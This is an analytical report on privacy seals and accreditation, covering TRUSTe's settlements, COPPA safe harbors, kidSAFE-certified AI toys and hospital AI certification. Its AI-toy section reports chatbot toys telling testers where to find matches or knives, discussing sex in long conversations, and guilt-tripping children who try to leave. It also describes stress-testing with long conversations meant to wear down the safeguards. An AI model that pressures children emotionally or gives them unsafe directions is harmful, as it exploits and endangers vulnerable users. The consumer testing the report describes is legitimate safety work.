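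A 12% refusal rate, if accurate, is compatible with adverse selection, however well TRUSTe screened its applicants. The rate doesn't show which applicants TRUSTe refused, so the share of untrustworthy applicants could fall anywhere between two extremes. Suppose the rate held for the 924 sites in Edelman's sample. If every refused applicant was trustworthy, about 4.8% of all applicants were untrustworthy (5.4% of the 88% that passed). If every refused applicant was untrustworthy, the share was about 16.8%. Both figures are well above the 2.5% for uncertified sites.

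The claim about changes is more interesting because it concerns improvement, which Edelman did not measure. But a reworded privacy policy would count as a change, and TRUSTe gave no breakdown, so the 100% figure could reflect real reform or only token changes.

TRUSTe's best objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for things its website seal did not cover. The seal placed no limits on how much email a site could send or what software it could offer, so a site could fail SiteAdvisor's tests and still meet TRUSTe's standard. Edelman answered that users treat such seals as general signs of good business practice. If so, the fault lay partly in a standard so narrow that a site could meet it and still expose visitors to spyware.

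The reply also addressed four sites that Edelman had criticized by name. Two, MaxMoolah and the advertising software maker Direct Revenue, had left the program. TRUSTe had never certified the third, FunWebProducts, but had listed it as a customer because of a database error. The fourth, Webhancer, kept its seal but would have to submit its software to a new certification program. In a comment below the post, Carolyn Hodge defended TRUSTe's approach but acknowledged that some companies were no longer in the program because Edelman had pointed them out.

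TRUSTe cited its public expulsion of Gratis Internet, another "free gift" company, as proof that it enforced its rules. New York's attorney general later sued Gratis for selling the personal details of 7.2 million users, contrary to its privacy policy. But according to Edelman, TRUSTe had investigated Gratis in 2004 after users complained and had cleared it.

### The missed reviews

In November 2014 the FTC announced that TRUSTe had agreed to settle charges that it deceived consumers. The agency's main allegation was that TRUSTe failed to conduct more than 1,000 annual reviews it had promised between 2006 and January 2013. In that time, a site's owners could have added trackers or changed its business model, and visitors would still have seen a current seal.

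The company's account makes the lapse look smaller. TRUSTe (2014) wrote that the missed reviews all involved clients on multi-year contracts and made up less than 10% of the reviews due in those years. *TRUSTe settles charges with US FTC* (Privacy Laws & Business, 2014) reports Babel's added explanation that over 90% of these clients had two-year contracts, so TRUSTe reviewed most of them every other year. If these figures are right, TRUSTe completed the great majority of its reviews, but it seems to have checked these clients when their contracts came up for renewal rather than when its published schedule required.

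The second charge concerned TRUSTe's status. Before 2008, TRUSTe required clients to describe it in their privacy policies as an "independent, non-profit organization". It told clients when its status changed, but kept recertifying some that had not updated the text, and the false description stayed on some sites until the fall of 2013. Any reviewer who read those policies could have spotted the error, since TRUSTe had written the sentence.

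All the commissioners supported the first charge, but Maureen Ohlhausen dissented from the second, arguing in an FTC statement that the wording was true when TRUSTe supplied it. Ramirez, Brill and McSweeny (2014) replied in *Statement of Chairwoman Ramirez, Commissioner Brill, and Commissioner McSweeny* that TRUSTe could have refused to recertify clients until they corrected the text.

TRUSTe neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's final order, issued in March 2015, required the company to pay $200,000 and barred it from misrepresenting how or how often it reviews clients. For ten years, TRUSTe also had to give the FTC a sworn yearly statement on its COPPA program, covering the number of new seals and how it assessed applicants and existing members. It had to keep detailed records of complaints, disciplinary actions and those assessments. The order lasts until at least 2035.

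The FTC charged TRUSTe with breaking a promise about its procedures. It did not allege that any certified website had mishandled personal data. A broken promise is easier to prove than a careless assessment, so the case put more pressure on certifiers to carry out the reviews they advertise than to make them thorough.

### Trackers on children's websites

New York's case dealt more directly with the quality of TRUSTe's work. In 2016 the state's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, accused Viacom, Mattel, Jumpstart and Hasbro of letting outside companies track children on their websites. The first three paid a combined $835,000. Hasbro, a member of TRUSTe's COPPA program, paid no fine, according to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Settles Probe Over Children's Privacy Certifications*. In practice, deemed compliance can spare a certified company a penalty that uncertified companies pay for similar alleged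 tracking.

Schneiderman then turned to the certifier. IAPP's *New York AG settles with TRUSTe over COPPA safe harbor program* explains that his office had investigated Hasbro and the game company Roblox, both former TRUSTe clients, and found illegal trackers on their sites. TRUSTe had software that could detect trackers, and it scanned its clients' sites. But InfoLawGroup's *NY AG Settles with TRUSTe Over its COPPA Safe-Harbor Program* (2017) lists three failures that the state alleged:

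- TRUSTe left most or all of its clients' children's pages out of the scans.
- It did not give clients the relevant results.
- When a scan did find a tracker, TRUSTe accepted the client's word that the tracker complied with COPPA.

The third allegation matters most for the design of other programs, because a technical test adds little if the certifier lets the client explain away the result.

TRUSTe settled in April 2017 for $100,000. The law firm Hunton (2017) reports that TRUSTe's COPPA program had 32 customers in the period at issue. Hunton also reports that the company agreed to review each customer every year, require customers to assess their own data collection thoroughly, and train its assessors regularly. It also had to scan a substantial portion of its clients' sites. Babel said that the investigation concerned the period before the FTC's order became final in March 2015, and that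 TRUSTe had already begun changing its process.

The law firm King & Spalding (2017) reports that the FTC voted 2–0 to approve a modified version of TRUSTe's COPPA program less than four months after the settlement. The vote concerned the program's guidelines, not how well TRUSTe applied them.

### Aristotle's removal

Aristotle mainly supplied data and technology to political campaigns. The FTC approved its COPPA program in 2012 by a vote of 4–0.

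Early in 2021 the FTC warned Aristotle that it might not have monitored its members enough. The FTC considered Aristotle's reply inadequate, and staff told the company they planned to recommend revoking its approval. Aristotle withdrew on June 1. On August 4 the FTC announced that it had removed Aristotle from the list of approved programs, the first removal since the COPPA rule took effect two decades earlier.

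Members lost their favorable legal treatment and again faced ordinary FTC enforcement. Aristotle's chief executive, John Phillips, said only "two or three small clients" had used the service in recent years, according to MediaPost's *Aristotle Removed From COPPA 'Safe Harbor' Program*. MLex's *Aristotle International says it respected COPPA privacy rules* (2021) summarizes a statement in which the company called its withdrawal a business decision and denied ever failing to follow the enforcement standards.

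The FTC did not say in its announcement what Aristotle had failed to check or whether any child's data had leaked as a result. Both accounts may be partly true, since a program with two or three clients earns little money to spend on monitoring. Small programs may therefore need closer oversight, even though each covers few children.

Samuel Levine, then acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, blamed the funding model, saying there was a "clear conflict of interest" when companies pay their own supervisor. The lawyers Millar and Marshall objected that industry money has long supported self-regulatory programs and does not necessarily remove their independence. They described COPPA's safe harbors as largely successful over more than twenty years. BBBOnLine's result suggests that their general point about funding is sound, but the lawyers offered no measurements of certified products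 to show that the safe harbors had succeeded.

### How much these actions deter

A certifier deciding whether to skimp on reviews would weigh the savings against the chance of getting caught and the likely penalty. TRUSTe's experience gave other certifiers little reason to fear either.

The missed reviews continued for about seven years, and nearly two more passed before the FTC announced the case. The false description of TRUSTe as a non-profit lasted five years. In New York, investigators found the certifier's failures only after examining its clients' websites. Years earlier, Edelman had similarly noted that proof of violations by TRUSTe's members had come from outside complaints rather than from TRUSTe. Aristotle is a partial exception, because the FTC raised its concerns through its own oversight of the program.

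The payments were small. The $200,000 TRUSTe paid the FTC equaled 4% of its 2006 licensing revenue, and probably a smaller share of its revenue by 2014, since its number of customers had more than doubled between 2009 and 2011. It was also less than $200 for each missed review. The order described the money as disgorgement, meaning the surrender of gains, but a proper review of a company's privacy practices would probably cost more than $200. If so, TRUSTe still saved money by skipping the reviews, before counting legal costs and damage to its reputation. The Center for Digital Democracy says consumer and child-health groups challenged the settlement while it was still a proposal.

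The order made repeating the conduct much riskier for TRUSTe. According to the FTC, each violation of the order could bring a civil penalty of up to $16,000. Another thousand missed reviews could therefore, in principle, cost TRUSTe $16 million. But the order applied only to TRUSTe, so another certifier that did the same thing for the first time could expect treatment similar to what TRUSTe received in 2014.

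Some evidence suggests that TRUSTe's COPPA program remained weak after the order. In tests that Reyes and colleagues began in late 2016, its apps had a worse record on location and contact details than those of any other program with more than a handful of apps. The sample was small and disputed, so this result is only a warning sign, but it is hard to reconcile with a strong deterrent effect.

Removal from the list is a heavier sanction than any of these payments because it ends a certifier's power to offer legal protection. It also hurts clients that did nothing wrong, so the FTC may hesitate to remove a program with many clients. Aristotle had almost none, while TRUSTe, which had more clients and a longer record of problems, was still on the list in 2025, according to GALA's *The FTC Finalizes Amendments to the COPPA Rule*.

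After Aristotle's removal, Levine promised to scrutinize the other programs. No COPPA certifier appears to have been publicly sanctioned since then. The remaining programs may have improved, or the FTC may not have looked hard enough to find their failures.

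## AI toys sold with a children's privacy seal

kidSAFE, one of the six remaining COPPA certifiers, also certifies toys that talk. One of them is Miko 3, a small wheeled robot with a screen for a face, which its maker, Miko, marketed for ages 5 to 10 at $199. The robot contains a generative AI chatbot, so it composes a new answer to whatever a child asks. In the winter of 2025–26 Miko was advertising kidSAFE's top seal while a consumer group and the staff of two US senators were testing the robot themselves. Their results show what the seal was worth on an AI product.

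### What the kidSAFE seals cover

kidSAFE has three main levels of seal. kidSAFE's *About our seals* lists the rules for each, which apply where they are relevant to the product:

| Seal | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| kidSAFE-LISTED | The product is designed for children, families or schools |
| kidSAFE-CERTIFIED | Safety measures for chat, parental controls over the child's account, procedures for complaints, age-appropriate content and advertising |
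| kidSAFE+ COPPA | All the rules for kidSAFE-CERTIFIED, plus parental notice and consent, parental access to the child's data, data security procedures and a privacy policy that complies with COPPA |

Only kidSAFE's top seal offers legal protection under COPPA. According to kidSAFE's *Who is this Seal for?*, AI toys are eligible, and a company seeking the seal must pay for membership, undergo an audit, fix any gaps with kidSAFE's guidance and repeat the process every year.

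COPPA covers only data, but kidSAFE's top seal also includes the rule on age-appropriate content, so a parent could reasonably assume that kidSAFE had checked the robot's conversation. Yet kidSAFE says on its website that it does not rate the "age-appropriateness" of a product's language, images or videos, although it considers whether content is appropriate in its overall review. It is hard to tell from the rule and this statement what the seal guarantees about a chatbot.

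Miko's advertising left out this uncertainty. In a December 2 press release, Miko (2025) wrote that kidSAFE had awarded its top seal to Miko 3 and the smaller Miko Mini for three years, "confirming they are safe and privacy-compliant AI toys". In the same release, kidSAFE's founder, Shai Samet, praised Miko for building in age-appropriate safety and privacy controls. Miko pays kidSAFE for membership, so Samet was endorsing a paying client.

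Other descriptions could also lead buyers to overestimate the seal. The Washington Post's *A teddy bear powered by AI told safety testers about knives* (2025) calls the seal "a federally approved standard", but the FTC has approved only kidSAFE's COPPA guidelines, not the robot. The trade magazine TWICE's *Miko To Implement ON/OFF Toggle For AI Features In Its Educational Toys* calls Miko's own technology "KidSafe AI", which is almost identical to the certifier's name.

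### How the toys behaved in tests

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer advocacy group, bought four AI toys for its toy safety report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). One could not stay connected to the internet. The report describes tests of the other three: Miko 3; Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy; and Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio that is unrelated to the chatbot of the same name.

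The researchers asked the toys about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs, violence and religion. They tried both brief exchanges and conversations of ten minutes to an hour, because chatbots' safeguards often weaken as a conversation goes on. They set the child's age to 5 for many of the tests on Miko 3 and Grok. They also tried to end conversations, used the parental controls and read the privacy policies.

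Kumma performed worst. It told researchers where to find knives, pills and matches, and in long conversations it described sexual practices in detail and introduced new ones itself. It also worked without asking for a parent's consent. Miko 3 and Grok usually declined to answer or suggested asking an adult. But with the age set to 5, Miko 3 told a researcher that matches might be "in the kitchen drawer or near the fireplace", and both toys said where to look for plastic bags.

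Miko 3 also discouraged researchers from leaving. When one asked "Can I go now?", the robot made a scared face, shook its body from side to side and suggested another activity. It said "I would feel very sad if you went away" when asked how it would feel if the user left. When a researcher wanted to play with friends, it started a nursery rhyme video. The robot gave children virtual gems for playing every day and sometimes suggested content that required a paid subscription.

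Miko advertised parental controls that let subscribers limit screen time, but the limits applied only to part of the companion phone app. When the researchers set a limit of 30 minutes a day with a break every 15 minutes, the robot kept running and gave no reminders. The app reported 19 minutes of use in a week when the researchers used the robot for over an hour.

These tests show what the toys could do, but not how often they would do it with a child. The testers were adults looking for failures, and the toys could answer the same question differently each time. For its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), Common Sense Media tested Miko 3 along with Curio's plush alien, Grem, and a stuffed dinosaur called Bondu. It judged 27% of their outputs inappropriate for children, including some about self-harm and drugs. That figure combines all three toys, so it is not a failure rate for Miko 3.

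PIRG's comparison is only weak evidence in the seal's favor, because it rests on one good result among three toys. Miko 3 handled sexual topics far better than Kumma, whose maker did not claim robust safeguards on its website. Miko 3's poor memory may explain some of the difference, since the robot remembered at most a few prompts at a time and so was hard to lead gradually toward a forbidden topic.

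### Thousands of replies open to anyone

In December 2025, senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked six toy companies, including Miko and Curio, what safeguards their AI toys had. Miko cited its kidSAFE certification when answering their questions about COPPA. The senators' staff then recorded the data passing between a Miko 3 and the company's servers, much as researchers had done with children's apps in 2018.

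Anyone could download what appeared to be all of the Miko 3 toy's spoken replies, according to a letter to Miko from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn (2026). The files covered the toy's side of thousands, possibly tens of thousands, of conversations going back to December. *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker for Exposing Sensitive Data*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, adds that the replies often included names and details of the conversations.

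Miko's chief executive, Sneh Vaswani, denied any "breach or leak of user data". Vaswani said Miko did not store children's voice recordings and that no children's voices or personal information were publicly accessible. 700WLW's *AI Toy Maker Reportedly Exposed Thousands Of Responses To Children* (2026) reports that NBC News viewed the files and found no recordings of children, but could follow conversations from the robot's replies alone. The files were no longer accessible by the afternoon of February 11, the day the senators sent the letter.

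The denial is right about the children's voices but unconvincing about the rest. A reply that repeats a child's name and what the child has just said reveals information about that child, even if the voice isn't the child's. It is less clear that this counts as personal information under COPPA, because a first name alone may not qualify. The senators also showed that outsiders could download the files, but not that anyone had misused them.

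### What did kidSAFE test?

In their February letter, the senators asked Miko, "What testing did kidSAFE do of Miko's devices prior to certification?" They also asked which AI models the robot used and why the replies were unprotected.

Curio had told the senators that kidSAFE audited one of its toys in 2024. In their letter to Curio, also published by the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn (2026), the senators asked which "potentially problematic topics" kidSAFE had raised with the toy and how it had tried to "jailbreak" the toy, meaning to get around the chatbot's safeguards. The wording suggests that kidSAFE tested at least one toy's conversation, which goes well beyond reading a privacy policy. But the senators didn't name the toy, give the results or say whether it received a seal.

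The senators wanted answers by February 25, 2026. It is unclear whether either company replied. Without the test records, outsiders can't tell how hard kidSAFE tried to make the toys fail.

### Three explanations for a failure

When a certified product proves unsafe, the seal may never have covered the hazard, the certifier may have missed a hazard that the seal did cover, or the company may have changed the product after the check. Each calls for a different remedy: a broader standard, a better test or more frequent checks. The evidence supports different explanations for different incidents:

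| Incident | Most relevant kidSAFE rule | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Miko 3 discouraged users from leaving | None listed | The seal did not cover it |
| Miko 3 told a user where to find matches | Age-appropriate content | Unclear coverage or a missed hazard |
| Miko 3's time limits did not work | Parental controls | Probably a missed hazard |
| Anyone could download Miko 3's replies | Data security | A missed hazard or a later change |
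| Curio's Grok recorded nearby conversations whenever it was on | Parental notice and consent | The seal probably allowed it |

The clearest gap in kidSAFE's rules is that they don't cover emotional pressure. kidSAFE could have applied every rule and still certified a robot that told children it would be sad if they left. Miko responded to PIRG's findings in November 2025 by citing the seal, which didn't address the complaint about how the robot reacted when users tried to leave.

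The answer about matches is harder to classify because kidSAFE has made conflicting statements about content. Even a certifier that tested for such answers could miss them by chance. If a toy gives a dangerous answer one time in 20, a tester who asks once has a 95% chance of missing it, and one who asks 20 times still has a 36% chance. A certificate for a chatbot therefore means little unless the certifier discloses how many times it asked each question.

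Chance is unlikely to explain why certification didn't catch the problem with the time limits, since anyone who set a limit and waited half an hour would have seen it. kidSAFE could argue that its rule covers control over a child's account, not time spent with the robot. If the rule does cover time limits, kidSAFE most likely didn't check them, although Miko could have changed the feature after its last audit.

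The top seal explicitly covers data security, so narrow coverage cannot explain the exposed replies. Miko may have left the files open after passing its latest audit, or kidSAFE may not have checked. The dates that would show which happened are not public. kidSAFE also offers a separate seal for products that pass "more advanced technical cybersecurity testing", which it says is meant for riskier products such as those with chat, connected hardware or AI. This suggests that the ordinary COPPA audit tests security less thoroughly, even for the products that most need it.

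Curio's always-on microphone may have been compatible with the seal, since parents can consent to recording, perhaps without realizing that the toy will also record visitors. PIRG's researchers were surprised when Curio's toy Grok joined a conversation they were having nearby.

Curio's toys also show why an audit of an AI product can become outdated. Curio's privacy policy once listed OpenAI and Perplexity among the companies that might collect children's information, but it had removed both names by February 2026, and the senators asked why. If Curio had switched to a different AI model, kidSAFE's 2024 conversation tests would be weak evidence of how the toy on sale behaves. In 2025, a friend of a *New York Times* reporter got another Curio toy to say where to find bleach, knives, matches and guns, but only after pressing it. kidSAFE may have missed this hazard, the toy may have changed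 after the audit, or kidSAFE may have audited a different toy.

### Changes after the tests

Miko has since added a switch that lets parents turn off open-ended AI conversation but keep stories, games and lessons. According to a Miko help page, open-ended conversation is off by default for new users but stays on for existing users unless a parent turns it off. This protects new buyers well because they get the safest setting without doing anything, but it does less for families that already own the robot.

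PIRG tested Miko 3 again for its 2026 report. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that the robot was less likely to protest when researchers ended a conversation. Miko says PIRG also found that it had the most consistent safeguards. These improvements followed public criticism, which came after three years of certification. This suggests that the criticism did more than the seal, though kidSAFE may also have asked for changes in private.

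Public criticism did not get every company to fix its toys. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports on new tests of seven toys. Kumma, which FoloToy had temporarily withdrawn from sale, now cut off inappropriate conversations. Alilo had promised a rigorous review after its plastic bunny failed PIRG's tests in 2025, but the toy again gave sexually explicit answers. Curio's Grok still listened whenever it was on.

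### Regulators, states and stores

Existing toy safety law does little to address what a talking toy says, such as an explanation of how to light a match. US children's products must pass third-party tests, but the hazards that Murray and colleagues list are physical and chemical, including lead, small parts, sharp edges and magnets.

In 2025, before the Miko 3 incidents, the FTC accused the toy maker Apitor of collecting children's locations without parental consent and ordered OpenAI and six other companies to report on how their chatbots may affect children. In March 2026 two other senators urged the FTC to investigate AI toy makers for deceptive marketing as well as COPPA violations, according to *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children* (2026), from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office. A COPPA safe harbor would not protect a company from a charge of deceptive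 marketing. The FTC does not appear to have brought a public case against Miko or Curio.

California went further in September 2026, enacting a four-year moratorium on making and selling certain AI companion toys for children under 16, starting January 1, 2027. New York followed in November with a five-year moratorium on certain AI chatbot toys for children aged 12 and under, starting February 22, 2027.

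Before either law took effect, Amazon removed AI toys from Miko, Curio and at least six other brands, according to the advocacy group Fairplay. More than 150 organizations and experts had asked it to stop selling AI toys until independent tests showed they were safe. Brands now need Amazon's approval and must meet extra safety and privacy requirements. Walmart says it blocks AI toys that don't meet its own certification requirements. Like Google's rules for children's apps, such policies can apply to every seller in a store. Fairplay has asked Amazon to make its approval process transparent, and notes that a few AI toys remained on sale. Miko was still citing its kidSAFE seal in December 2026.

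### New seals for children's AI

Newer seals address AI more directly, but the programs behind them probably don't thoroughly test how toys talk with children. kidSAFE now offers an AI Developer seal, which it describes as a "participant seal" showing the developer's commitment to safe, ethical and age-appropriate AI. That commitment is weaker evidence of safety than a test result would be. Miko's *Safety, Privacy & Responsible AI* mentions third-party AI safety evaluations but doesn't name the evaluators or give their findings.

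The engineering association IEEE (2026) has a more ambitious program, Responsible AI for Children, which certifies products against its standards for age-appropriate design and AI ethics. The program covers a product's whole life cycle, which could help address models that change after an audit. Its value for a talking toy will depend on whether assessors hold long, repeated conversations with the version on sale and retest it when the company changes the model.

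## Hospital accreditation and the new certificates for medical AI

In June 2026 the Joint Commission, a private body that inspects most American hospitals, launched a certificate for hospitals that use AI. Its main business is accreditation, the health care term for certifying a whole hospital or clinic. There is much better evidence about hospital accreditation than about children's privacy seals. Researchers have compared millions of patients at accredited and other hospitals, and government inspectors have rechecked the accreditors' work.

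### Deemed status in Medicare

A US hospital must meet federal health and safety conditions before Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, will pay it. To show that it meets them, the hospital can have a state agency inspect it or pay a private accreditor whose program the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) has approved. CMS then deems an accredited hospital to meet the conditions, and the state no longer inspects it routinely. In 2021, 82% of Medicare hospitals had this deemed status, according to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025). The Joint Commission accredited more than four-fifths of them.

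The arrangement closely resembles COPPA's deemed compliance. In both, the government approves private rules that must be at least as protective as its own, and firms choose and pay their certifier. But an app company that joins no COPPA program will probably never be inspected, while a hospital must be inspected to receive Medicare money. Hospital accreditors must arrive unannounced at least every three years, watch staff treat patients, examine the building and read medical records.

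The biggest difference between hospital accreditation and the COPPA programs is that the government checks the hospital accreditors' work. CMS has long sent state inspectors to a sample of accredited facilities within 60 days of the accreditor's visit to see what the accreditor missed. The FTC has no comparable routine for the COPPA programs.

### Patients at accredited and state-inspected hospitals

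Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018), in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies inspected. They used Medicare records of 4.2 million admissions in 2014, covering 15 common medical conditions and six types of surgery. They adjusted for patients' age, sex, poverty and other illnesses, and for each hospital's size, region, ownership and teaching status.

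| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% | No |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% | No |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% | Yes |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% | No |
| Patients' rating of their experience (out of 5 stars) | 3.2 | 3.4 | Yes |

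Lam and colleagues concluded that accreditation "is not associated with lower mortality", which is slightly too strong for the medical patients. The difference in deaths would have been statistically significant at the usual threshold, but the researchers had set a stricter one because they were making four main comparisons. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points in favor of accredited hospitals. The data therefore suggest a small advantage but don't establish one.

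Porter reports in *Biased Against Accredited Hospitals?* that the Joint Commission issued a formal rebuttal. The columnist Pellegrini argued in the American College of Surgeons' *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus* (2019) that the accredited and state-inspected hospitals were too different to compare. The Joint Commission's group had 403 hospitals with at least 400 beds and 216 major teaching hospitals. The state-inspected group had four hospitals of that size and no major teaching hospitals. Large teaching hospitals treat the sickest patients, and billing records don't show how sick a patient was on arrival. Small hospitals also rarely perform four of the six operations, so the result for surgery comes mostly from hip replacements.

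These are serious objections. Statistical adjustment for size can't do much when one group has almost no large hospitals. But the bias could also favor accredited hospitals. Lam and colleagues expected hospitals with more money to choose accreditation, which would make accreditation look more effective than it is.

Pellegrini also calculated that the differences, applied to more than 3 million patients, amounted to 12,000 fewer deaths at Joint Commission hospitals. This undercuts the first argument, because if the hospitals are too different for a valid comparison, the same comparison can't show that accreditation saved 12,000 lives.

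Both groups had to meet the same federal conditions, so the study compared private inspection with public inspection and can't show what either achieves over no inspection. Patients could tell little from accreditation about which hospital was safer. The result is more favorable to accreditation as a government policy, because the study found no sign that patients fared worse where private inspectors had replaced public ones.

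The choice of accreditor seems to matter little too. Lam and colleagues found no significant difference in deaths or readmissions between hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission and those that used its competitors. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026) compared 946 large Joint Commission hospitals with 97 that used DNV, a competitor that visits every year. Of 24 measures, only heart failure deaths differed significantly, with fewer at Joint Commission hospitals. With 24 comparisons at the usual threshold, chance alone would produce about one such result. Kayfes did not adjust for differences between the hospitals, but the data show no sign that DNV's more frequent visits led to better care.

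Research from other countries is more mixed. The 2021 systematic review *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* counted 15 studies that found benefits for patients' clinical outcomes and five that found none. Several of the favorable studies compared hospitals by how closely they complied with an accreditor's standards. Their results may reflect selection, since well-run hospitals may both meet more standards and have fewer patient deaths.

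*Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* followed hospitals over time and used a comparison group, which makes it better evidence of whether accreditation improves care. It found no significant overall gain in effectiveness, efficiency or safety. Deaths in hospital may have risen after accreditation. The researchers considered whether accredited hospitals had begun to receive sicker patients, but could not determine the cause.

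### Care during inspection weeks

*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) used the Joint Commission's surprise visits as a natural experiment. It covered Medicare admissions at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012, comparing patients who arrived during an inspection week with those who arrived at the same hospital in the three weeks before or after it.

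This design avoids the main weakness of Lam and colleagues' comparison because each hospital serves as its own control. Patients could not choose an inspection week, and those who came during one had similar characteristics and reasons for admission to patients who came in other weeks.

Of the patients admitted during inspections, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points, or about 290 fewer deaths among the 245,000 patients admitted in inspection weeks. At major teaching hospitals, the death rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93% during inspections.

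The confidence interval for the overall result nearly reached zero, so Barnett and colleagues also ran a check that did not depend on the usual formulas. They assigned random inspection dates to the hospitals 1,000 times and measured the change in deaths each time. The real dates produced a larger drop than 99.5% of the random ones.

It is unclear why fewer patients died. Infections and most of the other safety measures that inspectors care about did not change significantly. In Miller's *Under Scrutiny*, a Harvard Medical School article on the study, the researchers suggest that staff were more alert because someone was watching. The benefit disappeared soon after the inspectors left.

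If that explanation is right, an inspection improves care, but a certifier that judges a hospital by what it sees during a visit sees better care than patients receive in an ordinary week. Even a surprise visit doesn't solve this, because staff know about it once it begins. Records from the preceding months would be harder to improve for a visit.

The study can't measure the lasting effects of accreditation. If a hospital bought safer equipment to satisfy the Joint Commission, patients would benefit before, during and after the visit, so comparing inspection weeks with other weeks wouldn't show the benefit. The Joint Commission accepted the study's practical lesson and urged hospitals to find out what they do differently in inspection weeks and do it all year (Becker's Hospital Review, *Patient mortality drops during inspections*).

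### Serious problems that accreditors missed

When state inspectors recheck an accredited facility, they look for "condition-level" deficiencies, meaning failures to meet an entire Medicare condition. CMS then calculates a disparity rate, the share of rechecked facilities where the state found such a deficiency and the accreditor had recorded nothing comparable.

The regulation, in a copy on CustomsMobile, gives an example in which state inspectors visit 200 facilities and find serious deficiencies at 60. The accreditor had found comparable problems at only 22 of those, so it missed them at 38. The disparity rate is 19%, because it divides those 38 by all 200 facilities inspected. The accreditor missed problems at 63% of the 60 deficient facilities.

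The real rates have been much higher. Plunkett reports in *Increased CMS Oversight Puts Pressure on AOs to Spot Problems* that the disparity rate was 46% for fiscal year 2016, up from 38% and 39% in earlier years. At nearly half of the facilities they rechecked, state inspectors found a serious problem that the accreditor had missed. Among the facilities that had a serious problem, the accreditor must have missed one at an equal or larger share.

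Many of these problems concerned buildings. Plunkett's *2020 Report to Congress* lists the physical environment, fire safety, infection control and patients' rights as the areas where accreditors missed the most problems. This may explain why patients at accredited hospitals did no worse than others even though accreditors missed so much. Poor fire protection can kill many people in a rare disaster, but in most years it would not affect a hospital's death rate.

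An accreditor could fairly dispute the measure. The two teams visit up to 60 days apart, and something may break in between. The regulation counts only deficiencies that the accreditor could reasonably have seen, but someone has to judge that after the fact. The formula also counts only what the state found and the accreditor missed, never the reverse. Two equally good teams would sometimes disagree about the same hospital, so the accreditor would have a disparity rate above zero even if it were as thorough as the state. To find out how much of the 46% is ordinary disagreement, CMS would have to send two state teams to the same hospitals and compare their findings.

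These flaws make the rate an imprecise measure of how much accreditors miss. They probably don't explain the whole gap, though, because many faults in a building last for years.

Accreditors' denial figures may also be unreliable. In fiscal year 2021, according to CMS, the Joint Commission surveyed 913 hospitals for Medicare and denied accreditation to four, while DNV surveyed 167 and denied 13. Part of the difference arises because accreditors must deny any hospital that has a serious deficiency on its first survey, and first surveys made up a quarter of DNV's total but only 4% of the Joint Commission's. But CMS also found that accreditors sometimes classed problems as less serious than their own inspectors' notes justified, which can reduce the number of denials.

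CMS's other measures of accreditors mostly tested their paperwork, such as whether their letters to hospitals contained the required information and whether their databases were up to date. Accreditors usually scored above 90%, but they could score that well while missing serious problems at hospitals. In 2020 CMS recognized that these measures did not assess how well accreditors judged hospitals, and it has been working on replacements.

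CMS stopped the rechecks in March 2020 because of the pandemic and did none in fiscal year 2021. Its report on that year, published in September 2025, therefore uses rechecks from before the suspension. CMS has also been trying another method, in which observers accompany the accreditor's inspectors and score their work. It ran 30 of these observations in fiscal year 2019, paused the pilot in August 2019 and resumed it in fiscal year 2024.

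Watching the inspectors avoids the problem of two visits on different dates. But the study of inspection weeks suggests that doctors and nurses do better work under observation. If so, the accreditor's inspectors probably do too, and CMS would overestimate how carefully they inspect hospitals when nobody is watching. A second inspection that the accreditor doesn't know about in advance is a better test of its ordinary work.

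Publishing the disparity rates can also give accreditors a reason to be strict. DNV advertises that CMS found it had by far the lowest rate in fiscal year 2018. Publication can counter the usual pressure on client-paid certifiers to be lenient, but only if hospitals want a strict inspection. A hospital that only wants Medicare's money may prefer an accreditor that misses problems. In February 2024, CMS proposed going further by requiring accreditors with poor scores to submit a correction plan that the public could read (Federal Register, 2024).

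### A certificate for hospitals that use AI

In June 2025 the Joint Commission (2025) announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit that clinicians founded to promote responsible AI in health care. The partners planned to write guidance, develop tools and create a certification program. They hoped to reach more than 80% of US health care organizations.

The Joint Commission and CHAI published their first guidance in September 2025. CHAI then developed it into detailed playbooks on topics including oversight committees, risk assessments and the supervision of outside vendors. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman describes the playbooks as a practical framework for organizations that want the Joint Commission's Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare certificate.

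The certificate is voluntary, and its standards include governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, and monitoring the safety and performance of AI tools. It certifies how a hospital chooses and supervises these tools. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* notes that the program does not validate or certify individual products. A patient therefore can't infer from the certificate that the software reading a scan is accurate.

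Certifiers have good reason to examine the hospital as well as the product. A tool that works well in a laboratory may do worse with a particular hospital's patients or equipment, and its supplier may change it after purchase. The hospital is in the best position to notice. But the certificate protects patients only if the hospital's monitoring catches errors and staff act on them. A hospital could have a committee, a policy and a training course without knowing how many tumors its software misses.

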